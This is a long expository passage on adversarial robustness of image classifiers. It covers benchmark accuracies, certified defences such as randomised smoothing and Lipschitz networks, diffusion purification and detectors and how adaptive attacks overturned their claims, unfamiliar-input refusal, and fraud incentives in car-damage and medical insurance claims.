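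The top ImageNet figures in VanillaBench, 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust at 4/255, also belong to a MeanSparse network and come from AutoAttack alone. They may be too high, though probably not by much. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists 79.7% and 62.3% for an adversarially trained network of the same design, Swin-L, on 1,000 random ImageNet images. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so these records have stood for a long time for this field.

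### How much clean accuracy is lost

Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design to isolate the effect of adversarial training on accuracy. The losses below are average drops in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | Robust models | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) | 76.4% |
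| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) | 53.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) | 32.1% |

The approximate matches matter most on CIFAR-100, where only ten models have an exact counterpart. On ImageNet every match is exact, but Bunzel deliberately used ordinary networks trained with an older recipe rather than the improved one now available. A company choosing a robust network over the best ordinary version of it could therefore lose more than 8.5 points of accuracy. But the averages include models dating back to 2018, and recent ones lose less. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, and those from 2024 had 77.4%.

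Whether the loss is worth it depends on how many pictures attackers alter. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets every attacked picture wrong. If adversarial training costs c points of clean accuracy and gives a robust accuracy of r, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked pictures exceeds

c / (c + r)

With the ImageNet averages, this is 8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%. For the invented damage classifier in the previous section, which lost 4 points and kept 44% at 8/255, it is about 8%. Few insurers would expect adversarial pictures in that many of their claims. But the formula assigns the same cost to all errors, and a fraudulent payment may cost far more than mistakenly sending an honest claim to a person. It also leaves out attackers who give up when their first attempts fail.

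### Is the trade-off inherent?

In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial task to argue that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, however good the training. The non-robust features described earlier can illustrate their reasoning. Suppose the visible shape of a door panel predicts damage correctly 95% of the time, and a faint texture does so 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse the texture within the budget but can't change the shape. A classifier that uses the texture gets 99% right on clean pictures and nothing right under attack, while one that uses the shape gets 95% right in both cases. The robust classifier is 4 points less accurate on clean pictures because it can't safely use the texture, so training it on more pictures with the same two features would not close the gap.

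The argument is sound for such a task, but it doesn't establish how much of the accuracy loss on real photographs has this cause. The results with generated pictures suggest that a good part of the loss has other causes. The 2020 network's clean accuracy of 85.3% was not the limit for a robust classifier, since the 2023 network reached 93.3% while also resisting more attacks. Real photographs also contain many robust clues, not just one panel shape, and a better-trained network may learn to use more of them.

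Another way to recover accuracy on clean pictures is to combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one. RobustBench lists two such combinations for CIFAR-10. MixedNUTS has a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 69.7%, and adaptive smoothing has 95.2% and 68.1%. A single robust network of the design they use, also trained with 50 million generated pictures, has 93.3% and 70.7%. Mixing therefore gains about 2 points on clean pictures but loses 1 to 3 under attack, and the user has to run both networks. Lowering β in TRADES from 5 to 2 had a similar effect, gaining 3.5 points on clean pictures and losing 2.4 under attack. Mixing has a clear advantage only over low values of β, where going from 1 to 0.1 gained about 4 points on clean pictures but lost 18 under attack.

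Researchers sometimes average clean accuracy and accuracy under attack into a single score, as *Robust Alignment* does. By that measure, its 2020 and 2023 methods are nearly tied, at 65.60 and 65.65. But weighting the two equally would suit an insurer only if half of its pictures came from attackers, so Bunzel has good reason to keep the figures separate.

The budget itself can also create a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker with a budget of ε can move any input into a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Accuracy and robustness do conflict mathematically here, but the attack changes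 the correct label as well as the input, and a classifier shouldn't ignore such a change.

Attacks within the standard CIFAR-10 budget can also change what people see in real pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack and had three members of their own team and GPT-4 label the attacked versions. The three people gave the original label about 64% of the time on average. The researchers concluded that 727 of the pictures, or 7% of the whole test set, no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong object that the network predicted. Without the 727 pictures, robust accuracy would be 79.5% instead of 73.7%.

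If people would get all the other test pictures right, their accuracy on this attacked set would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas predict that networks' robust accuracy will level off at nearly the same figure, even with unlimited perfect training pictures. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure is based on only three people, and the pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels. A change of 8 levels may do less to hide an object in a larger photograph. No network is close to that ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around a billion times what their record network needed.

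### Training for one budget, meeting another

Adversarial training protects against the changes it includes, but other changes may still work. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is trained on changes of at most 8 levels per pixel value. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by 128 levels, sixteen times that limit. Conversely, changing all 3,072 values in the image by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Each budget allows changes that the other excludes, so training under one does not cover attacks under the other.

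In practice, robustness to one kind of perturbation sometimes extends to another. Mądry and colleagues' digit network, trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, kept good accuracy under ℓ2 changes large enough that they might confuse people. However, they tested the ℓ2 changes only with PGD, an attack that can miss errors. The network's accuracy also dropped sharply once the ℓ∞ budget went slightly above 0.3.

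*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of RobustBench's ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks and reports that testing with several norms reveals failures missed by testing with one. Some failures were inevitable, because its largest ℓ∞ budget was 0.3, almost ten times the budget used in training. The rankings by Scionis and colleagues are clearer evidence for testing with several norms, because they changed with the norm. A buyer should therefore ask which image changes the training included, especially if claimants can crop, rotate or retake their photographs, because no small norm budget covers those changes.

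### Do robust models classify as people do?

Adversarial training stops a network from relying on patterns that people can't see, so one might expect robust networks to classify unusual pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four robust ImageNet networks. For each picture, they picked two networks and two classes, such as lion and race car, and searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that one network confidently classified as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people judged the 1,008 resulting pictures by choosing between the same two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

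Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed around it. The design explains much of this closeness to 50%, so the figures alone don't show that robust networks do no better than chance. When two networks give opposite answers to a two-way question, every human choice agrees with exactly one of them, so the pair must average 50%. The four networks' figures do average 50%.

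However, the design did not force every network to score 50%, because one could have agreed with people nearly always and its rivals hardly ever. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The real result therefore shows that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others. Careless or confused participants don't explain the result either, because the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

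Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a better estimate of the general gap. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks had learned part of what people see in these pictures but missed a good deal. Agreement ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% across networks, with no clear link to robust accuracy.

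These strange pictures were chosen because robust networks classify them differently, and the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. Reznik and colleagues also tested no ordinary networks, so their results can't show whether adversarial training made the networks' answers closer to people's. Earlier work that they cite suggests that it does. When Golan and colleagues (2020) made small pictures that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. But the training objective controls a network's answers only within the budget around its training photographs. A photograph of a car crushed in a way that no training photograph shows is far outside that budget, and high robust accuracy is no evidence that the classifier will label it as a claims handler would.

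## Certified guarantees, input cleaning and detection

Attacks on an adversarially trained classifier give only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A certified defence proves a lower bound. For each picture, it calculates a certified radius, a distance within which no change can alter the label. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The classifier's true robust accuracy at that distance lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

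### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made certification practical for ImageNet-sized networks. Their method works with any existing classifier, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns whichever label the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the picture. In their experiments, the program handled each picture as follows:

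1. It made 100 copies and added a separate random number to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. The base classifier labelled the copies, and the most frequent label became the candidate.
3. The program made 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counted how many received the candidate label.
4. From this count, it calculated a cautious estimate p. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of the candidate label under noise is at least p.
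5. If p was above one half, it returned the label with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstained.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in the result on spheres. Suppose σ is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, and 99,100 of the 100,000 noisy copies of the driver's photograph get the label "repairable dent". The cautious estimate p is then about 0.99, and

R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

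No change with an ℓ2 norm below 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's label for this photograph, unless the estimate of p was among the 0.1% that invalidate the guarantee.

The proof rests on the fact that changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most votes stay the same. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose the most votes, given only that it starts with a share p. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the change, and its share falls to

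Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. For the driver's photograph and a change of size 1, this is Φ(2.326 − 2), or about 63%. The share reaches 50% at a size of 1.16. Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the proof needs no knowledge of the network's design. Without such knowledge, nobody can prove a larger radius either.

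A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph of this size. Spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, it allows each value to change by about 0.76 levels out of 255, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 permits changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 6.1, about five times the radius. The certificate is more useful against changes concentrated in a small share of the values. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 norm of 1 allows a change of the full 255 levels in one value, or of 8 levels in each of 1,000 values.

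The noise needed to certify this radius is far larger. With σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes each value by about 127 levels, so the base classifier has to train on very noisy pictures and loses accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested several noise levels on 500 ImageNet pictures, with a ResNet-50 as the base classifier. The accuracies are percentages.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius r | Certified accuracy at r |
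|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 1.0 | 37 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 3.0 | 12 |

Larger images tolerate more noise because it partly averages out over neighbouring pixels. Doubling the width and height allows roughly twice the σ and therefore twice the radius. But changing each pixel value by the same amount also gives twice the ℓ2 norm in the larger image, so the protection per value stays about the same.

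The number of copies limits the radius too. If 100 copies all get the same label, the cautious estimate is 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 with σ = 0.5. Even if 100,000 copies agree, the radius is no more than about 1.9. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

Predicting a label without a certificate takes much less computation. With σ = 0.25, a vote among 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions by altering a picture within the certified radius so that the vote is nearly even. The certificate rules out a different label, but it does not guarantee that the vote among a small sample of copies will be decisive.

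### Bounds calculated inside the network

Other methods avoid random sampling by calculating how far a change to the picture can move the network's scores. Interval bounds do this layer by layer. Suppose a unit in the first layer calculates 2x₁ − 3x₂ from pixel values of 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The lowest result is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. The next layer takes this range as input, and the process repeats up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for "repairable dent" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the label is certified.

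The ranges quickly become too wide because the calculation ignores connections between units. If two units always have the same value, between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, yet interval arithmetic allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The method may therefore fail to certify an image even when no allowed change could alter its classification. Exact methods avoid such failures, but Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that exact checking is NP-complete for common networks, which in practice rules it out for large ones.

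Lipschitz networks make the bound part of the design. A network's Lipschitz constant L is the most that its list of scores can move, in ℓ2 norm, for each unit of change to the picture. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2 · L for each unit, which gives the certified radius

(highest score − second highest score) / (√2 · L).

If a network with L = 1 gave the driver's photograph scores of 3.0 and 1.0, the radius would be 2.0/√2, or about 1.41. One pass through the network gives both the label and the certificate, which holds with certainty.

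Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a safe upper limit that is usually far too high. With 20 layers that can each double a change, the limit is about a million, and the driver's radius would shrink to about a millionth. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which rotate a list of numbers without stretching it. They must also train the network to produce large gaps between scores, which is difficult when the scores can change only slowly and the classes look alike.

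### The best certified accuracies

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest accuracies so far for Lipschitz networks on the standard tests and compares them with those of BRONet, the leading design of 2025. The table shows the accuracies of the best versions of both, in per cent. Both CIFAR-10 networks and the BRONet for ImageNet were trained on extra generated images.

| Network | Test pictures | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
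|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| BRONet (2025) | ImageNet | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

The radii are ℓ2 norms, so a radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 levels in one pixel value, or of less than a tenth of a level in every value of a 224 by 224 picture. Progress in 2026 was mostly in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was only half a point higher than BRONet's, although LipNeXt had 2 billion weights and BRONet had 86 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipNeXt, because BRONet used generated pictures and reached only 37.6% without them.

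At a radius of 1, a LipNeXt network trained for that distance certified 22.4% of ImageNet images, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% at the same radius seven years earlier with smoothing. Smoothing therefore still has the advantage at larger radii, if the user can run 100,000 passes per image and accepts a small chance that a certificate is wrong. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes both approaches as the state of the art for ℓ2 changes.

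Certified accuracy remains well below what adversarial training seems to achieve. In Bunzel's comparison, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks average 76.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at a smaller budget of 108/255, or about 0.42. Some of this gap is accuracy lost to the provable design, and some may be errors in the adversarially trained networks that no attack has found yet.

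### What a certificate does not cover

In their survey, Trusov and colleagues list three drawbacks of certified defences: they lower accuracy, take a lot of computation, and cover only small input changes under one preset measure. The limited coverage matters most for an insurer. Lipschitz networks have largely solved the computation problem when in use, but not in training.

If the driver photographs the same door in front of a different wall and half of the pixel values change by 100 levels, the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 108. This is more than ninety times the radius in the worked example, so the guarantee does not cover it. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) makes the same objection about attacks, noting that some changes exceed the certified radii but remain imperceptible.

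The guarantee also does not protect against a forged dent, because a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues stress. The smoothed classifier would label the forged picture "repairable dent" and might give it a large certified radius. The certificate would then guarantee the same wrong label for all similar pictures.

Stability can even be the wrong goal. A faint scratch on the door might be 20 pixels long and one pixel wide after the insurer's software has shrunk the photograph. If it darkens all three colours by 30 levels, the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.91. A classifier that labels the unscratched door "no damage" with a certified radius of 1.16 would then provably give the scratched door the same label. That radius is too large for an insurer that needs to detect such scratches.

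### Cleaning the picture with a diffusion model

Purification tries to remove the attack from a picture before classification, without changing the classifier. The best-known version, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The model learns to turn random noise into a realistic picture by removing a little noise at a time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add moderate noise to the submitted picture, remove it with the diffusion model, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

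"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" proves that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked pictures more alike, so the attack gets lost in the noise, but too much noise also destroys the object. In the paper's tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell. The paper uses the first tenth of the full noising process for CIFAR-10 and slightly more for ImageNet.

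DiffPure appeared to be more robust than adversarially trained networks. It had a clean accuracy of 89.0% on the full CIFAR-10 test set and a robust accuracy of 70.6% on 512 of those images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training images reached a robust accuracy of 65.2%. DiffPure also seemed to work against attacks it had not been trained for. In a test with a smaller network, its accuracy was 70.9% under an ℓ2 attack and 55.0% under an attack that slightly warps the image, compared with 19.2% and 4.8% for a network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes.

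But the test was too weak. A gradient attack on DiffPure needs the slopes of the whole process, including dozens of denoising steps, and storing all the intermediate results takes a great deal of memory. DiffPure's developers used a method that needs less memory and should give exact slopes in theory, but in practice depends on an imprecise numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, obtained more useful slopes from a shortened version of the process and measured a robust accuracy of 46.8%. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) then compared several published tests on DiffPure at the same budget:

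| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard approximation for defences without usable slopes | 81.4% |
| DiffPure's developers, 2022 | 71.3% |
| A test from another group, 2023 | 53.5% |
| Lee and Kim's recommended test | 51.1% |
| Li and colleagues' test, with full slopes and 200 steps | 45.8% |

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack at 45.7% with a single purification and 42.8% when averaging over 50 purifications. Differences of a few points mean little with only a few hundred test pictures, but the later results agree that the figure first reported for DiffPure was far too high. In these results, DiffPure is close to the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' original adversarially trained network and well below the current record of 73.7%.

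AutoAttack, the standard test suite, overstates DiffPure's robustness. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack but 46.8% under PGD averaged over the defence's random noise. This supports RobustBench's decision to exclude randomised defences from its ranking.

Like other random defences, DiffPure also has the weakness that resubmitting a picture can change its label. When Kassis and colleagues counted a picture as an error if any of several purifications led to a wrong label, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Taking the majority label over several purified copies helped only partly. They also argue that the basic idea of purifying with a diffusion model is flawed, because the model is itself a neural network that an attack can mislead. Their attacks outside the usual norm budgets brought robust accuracy close to zero even with majority voting.

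*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and mostly smooth or redirect the attacker's change. Newer purifiers may still improve on DiffPure. Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model specifically to remove attacks, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 4.4 points higher on average. *TARO* (2026) reports that its purifier remained substantially more robust under an attack by Kassis and colleagues that reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0%. Both results come from the purifiers' developers, and DiffPure's history is a reason to wait for outside tests.

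The DiffPure paper describes the method as too slow for real-time use, but Li and colleagues found that a faster sampling method with a single denoising step kept 91.8% clean and 41.4% robust accuracy. For damage claims, a more serious concern than speed is that purification may also remove signs of real damage. The DiffPure paper describes adversarial changes as small local structures that noise washes out, and a hairline scratch is also a small local structure. None of these studies tested whether fine damage survives purification, so an insurer would have to check this on its own photographs.

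### Detecting adversarial pictures

A detector only has to notice that somebody has tampered with a picture, so that the system can refuse it or pass it to a person. This seems easier than finding the right label, and by 2017 researchers had proposed many detectors. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of them, from seven papers, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Some used a second network trained to recognise attacked pictures, some looked for unusual statistics in the picture or the classifier's internal values, and others compared the classifier's answers before and after blurring or random changes.

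"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected: Bypassing Ten Detection Methods" considered three kinds of attacker. The first did not know about the detector, the second knew it completely, and the third knew its type but not its trained weights. Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than believed even against the first attacker. Against the second, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

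A detector's good first results can be misleading. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial images of digits when the attacker ignored it. Attackers who took the detector into account succeeded every time and needed only about 10% more change to the image on average. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the supposed telltale signs of adversarial images were side effects of particular attacks.

False alarms were another problem. On CIFAR-10, this detector and a similar one could catch 70% of attacks only by also flagging 40% of ordinary images. If an insurer received 10,000 photographs, 100 of them adversarial, a detector with these rates would flag 70 adversarial photographs and 3,960 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged photographs would be adversarial.

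*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gives a theoretical reason for scepticism by proving that a detector that works against every change up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that works up to ε/2. To classify a picture, the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 for a version that the detector accepts, and returns that version's label. If the submitted picture is within ε/2 of a clean one, the search must succeed, because the clean picture is in range. Any version it finds is within ε of the clean picture, and the detector rejects misclassified versions within that distance, so the returned label is correct.

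The search may take impossibly long, so the result doesn't rule out good detectors, but it helps a buyer judge a seller's claim. A CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier, however slow, with 90% at 8/255. The best reliable result for classifiers at 8/255 is 73.7%, so the detector claim would amount to a breakthrough in classification. The 2021 paper notes that developers of detectors never present their results that way.

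Carlini and Wagner's main conclusion, that a detector's success against attacks that ignore it is weak evidence that it will catch attacks designed to evade it, has held up. Tramèr's group found the same in 2020, when it tested thirteen defences that included detectors. One current response is to certify the detector as well, as *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* proposes for classifiers already in use. A certified detector has the same limits as other certified defences, including small radii. An uncertified detector may still be worth running if it needs little compute and rarely flags non-adversarial images, because some attackers will use downloaded software without adapting it. Detectors of AI-generated photographs, which the next section covers, look for different traces.

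### Refusing unfamiliar pictures

Many pictures that a classifier should not label involve no attack. A customer may upload a photo of a kitchen floor by mistake, or a photo of a type of vehicle missing from the training set. Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise such pictures by giving each input a familiarity score and refusing those below a cut-off.

The highest softmax probability is the obvious score to use but a poor guide, because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. The driver's photograph had class scores of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, which give a top probability of 0.82. Class scores of −7.0, −9.0 and −9.5 give the same top probability, even though every class scores much lower.

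The probability can also rise for reasons unrelated to evidence. If an unusual picture produced scores three times the driver's, the top probability would be 0.997. Training does little to prevent this because it rewards high probabilities on familiar pictures and normally includes no unfamiliar ones. Attacks exploit the same weakness, and in Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiment they led to confident wrong answers.

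Other scores keep some of the information that softmax discards. The energy score is

S(x) = ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ),

with the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar. It is 3.2 for the driver's photograph and −6.8 for the picture with the negative scores. Another approach measures how far the network's internal description of a picture is from those of the training pictures. Neither is reliable in every case, because an unfamiliar object can share enough features with a known class to produce high scores or a similar description.

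To set the cut-off, developers calculate the score for good photographs that they held back from training and decide what share of them they are willing to refuse. If they accept the top 95%, they refuse 5% of good photographs by design. They then need a separate collection of unfamiliar pictures to measure how many still get through. For the invented damage classifier, the results might be:

| Cut-off for the energy score | Good photographs refused | Unfamiliar pictures refused |
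|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 55% |
| 1.8 | 5% | 80% |
| 2.4 | 10% | 88% |

Suppose 200 of the next 10,000 pictures are unfamiliar. With the middle cut-off, the system refuses 160 of them along with 490 good photographs, so about three out of four refusals are unnecessary. The strictest cut-off catches only 16 more unfamiliar pictures but refuses another 490 good ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the customer after a refusal. Asking for another photograph or having a person look at the first one takes little effort, but rejecting the claim would be unjustified.

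The right-hand column is less certain than the middle one because it depends on which unfamiliar pictures the developers collected. A score that flags kitchens as unfamiliar may miss a car whose body material was not in the classifier's training data. The middle column can also change, since a cut-off set on summer photographs may reject far more than 5% of good photographs taken in snow.

A familiar-looking picture can still get a wrong label. For example, a network that has learned to rely on the land or water background in the Waterbirds data may give a waterbird on land a high familiarity score. An adversarial picture or a forged dent can also score high, and an attacker who knows how the score is computed can design an input to raise it, just as they can design one to evade a detector.

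The system may also refuse some customers' photographs more often than others'. Suppose one in ten customers has an old phone, and the system refuses 30% of their good photographs. The overall rate would still be 5% if it refused about 2.2% of everyone else's. An insurer that checked only the overall rate would not notice that customers with old phones had to retake their photographs almost fourteen times as often.

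## Photographs in insurance claims

Once an insurer has accepted a driver's photograph as clear and familiar, software now helps it decide what is damaged, what the repair will cost and whether the driver is telling the truth. A faint adversarial change to the photograph could in principle mislead the software, but the fraud that insurers report involves reused, edited and generated pictures, which can also mislead a claims handler.

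### From a dent to a payment

The details vary between insurers, but an automated system handles claim photographs roughly as follows:

1. A detector finds the damage and draws a box or outline around it.
2. A classifier names the damaged part and the type of damage, such as a dent in the left rear door.
3. Another classifier judges severity, which often comes down to whether a garage can repair the part or has to replace it.
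4. Estimating software turns these answers into a price, using tables of parts, paint and labour.
5. A search program compares the photographs with those from earlier claims, and other programs look for signs of forgery.
6. A routing rule pays the claim, asks for more photographs or sends the claim to a person.

Suppose labour costs £60 an hour. Repairing the driver's door takes four hours and £220 of paint, for a total of £460. Replacing it takes three hours, a £650 door and the same paint, for a total of £1,050. If the insurer automatically pays claims of up to £1,000, wrongly classifying a repairable door as needing replacement more than doubles the estimate and sends the claim to a person. If the software gets the location, part, type and severity of the damage right 95% of the time each, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right in only 81% of claims.

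Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, tested one of these steps, naming the type of damage. They took 1,500 car photographs from a public competition, each labelled as a crack, scratch, dent, flat tyre, broken lamp or shattered glass, and kept 300 for the final test. They compared a conventional image network with GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, with and without fine-tuning (further training on the car photographs). Fine-tuned GPT-4o classified 88.0% of the test photographs correctly, the conventional network 83.7% and GPT-4o without fine-tuning 82.3%. The first two differ by only 13 photographs, so part of the gap may be chance, and Hatzesberger and Nonneman call their performance comparable.

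Hatzesberger and Nonneman used only photographs of damaged cars and told the model so in the prompt. Their results therefore can't show how often the model would report a dent in an undamaged door or miss a real one, which is what matters most for fraud. They also asked the fine-tuned model where the damage was, but the photographs had no location labels to check against. In the three examples they print, it correctly placed the broken glass on the windscreen and the dent on the rear bumper, but did not identify which tyre was flat. They suggest that such models could give a first estimate of severity and cost, but did not test this. They also did not systematically vary the conditions in which the photographs were taken, and the earlier results on new cameras and backgrounds are a reason to expect lower accuracy on customers' own pictures. Newer multimodal models may well do better than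 GPT-4o, but an insurer would still have to run these tests.

Companies already produce automated estimates in large numbers. In December, Jergler (2026) reported in *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* that Encircle, a claims app, produces about 1,000 AI-written scopes of work a day. A scope lists the repairs needed, and the company feeds it into estimating software. One of Encircle's developers said that contractors' data had become "90% more accurate". Nobody can compare that figure with a test accuracy without knowing what the company measured and against what.

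Customers' experience is more mixed. A director at J.D. Power, a market research company, told Jergler that some customers feel nobody looks at their photographs and resent having to take the car to a repair shop afterwards for a final estimate. However, the visit means that somebody sees the car itself before the insurer settles the full amount.

### The motive in medical billing

The most developed argument that people will attack classifiers for insurance money comes from medicine. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers modelled on leading medical systems of the time, one each to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of moles.

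They attacked all three with PGD and with a conspicuous patch like the "toaster" sticker. For the black-box tests, they created the attacks on a separately trained network of the same design and transferred them to the target. As a control, they pasted in patches made from real medical images that the classifier had assigned most confidently to the wrong class. The accuracies are percentages.

| Pictures | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
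|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Patch from a real picture | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

Even the weakest attack made each two-class classifier perform worse than random guessing. But the networks had no defences, and the black-box attacker knew which network design to copy. Finlayson and colleagues thought this knowledge was realistic because most medical image classifiers at the time started from one of a few published networks. They judged the PGD changes imperceptible by looking at them and did not test this with doctors.

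*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, discusses who would do this, starting from how American doctors get paid. A doctor reports each visit as a set of codes for diagnoses and treatments, and the insurer's software approves or rejects them. Some doctors "upcode", billing for a related but more expensive service than the one they provided.

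Other adjustments are harder to condemn because the billing codes are accurate, even though the doctor chooses them with the insurer's response in mind. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It recommended billing instead for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues conclude that the incentive to shape the software's inputs already exists, and that it will extend to images once insurers demand them as proof.

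One example is an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a classifier finds melanoma. Dishonest clinics might first submit pictures of other patients' moles. Once the insurer checks whose mole it is, the clinics would have a reason to make faint changes to the right patient's picture instead. In a demonstration, a change of this kind switched the classifier's rating of a mole from benign, with more than 99% confidence, to malignant, with 100% confidence. Doctors also disagree about some moles, so a human reviewer could not easily prove that a borderline label was wrong.

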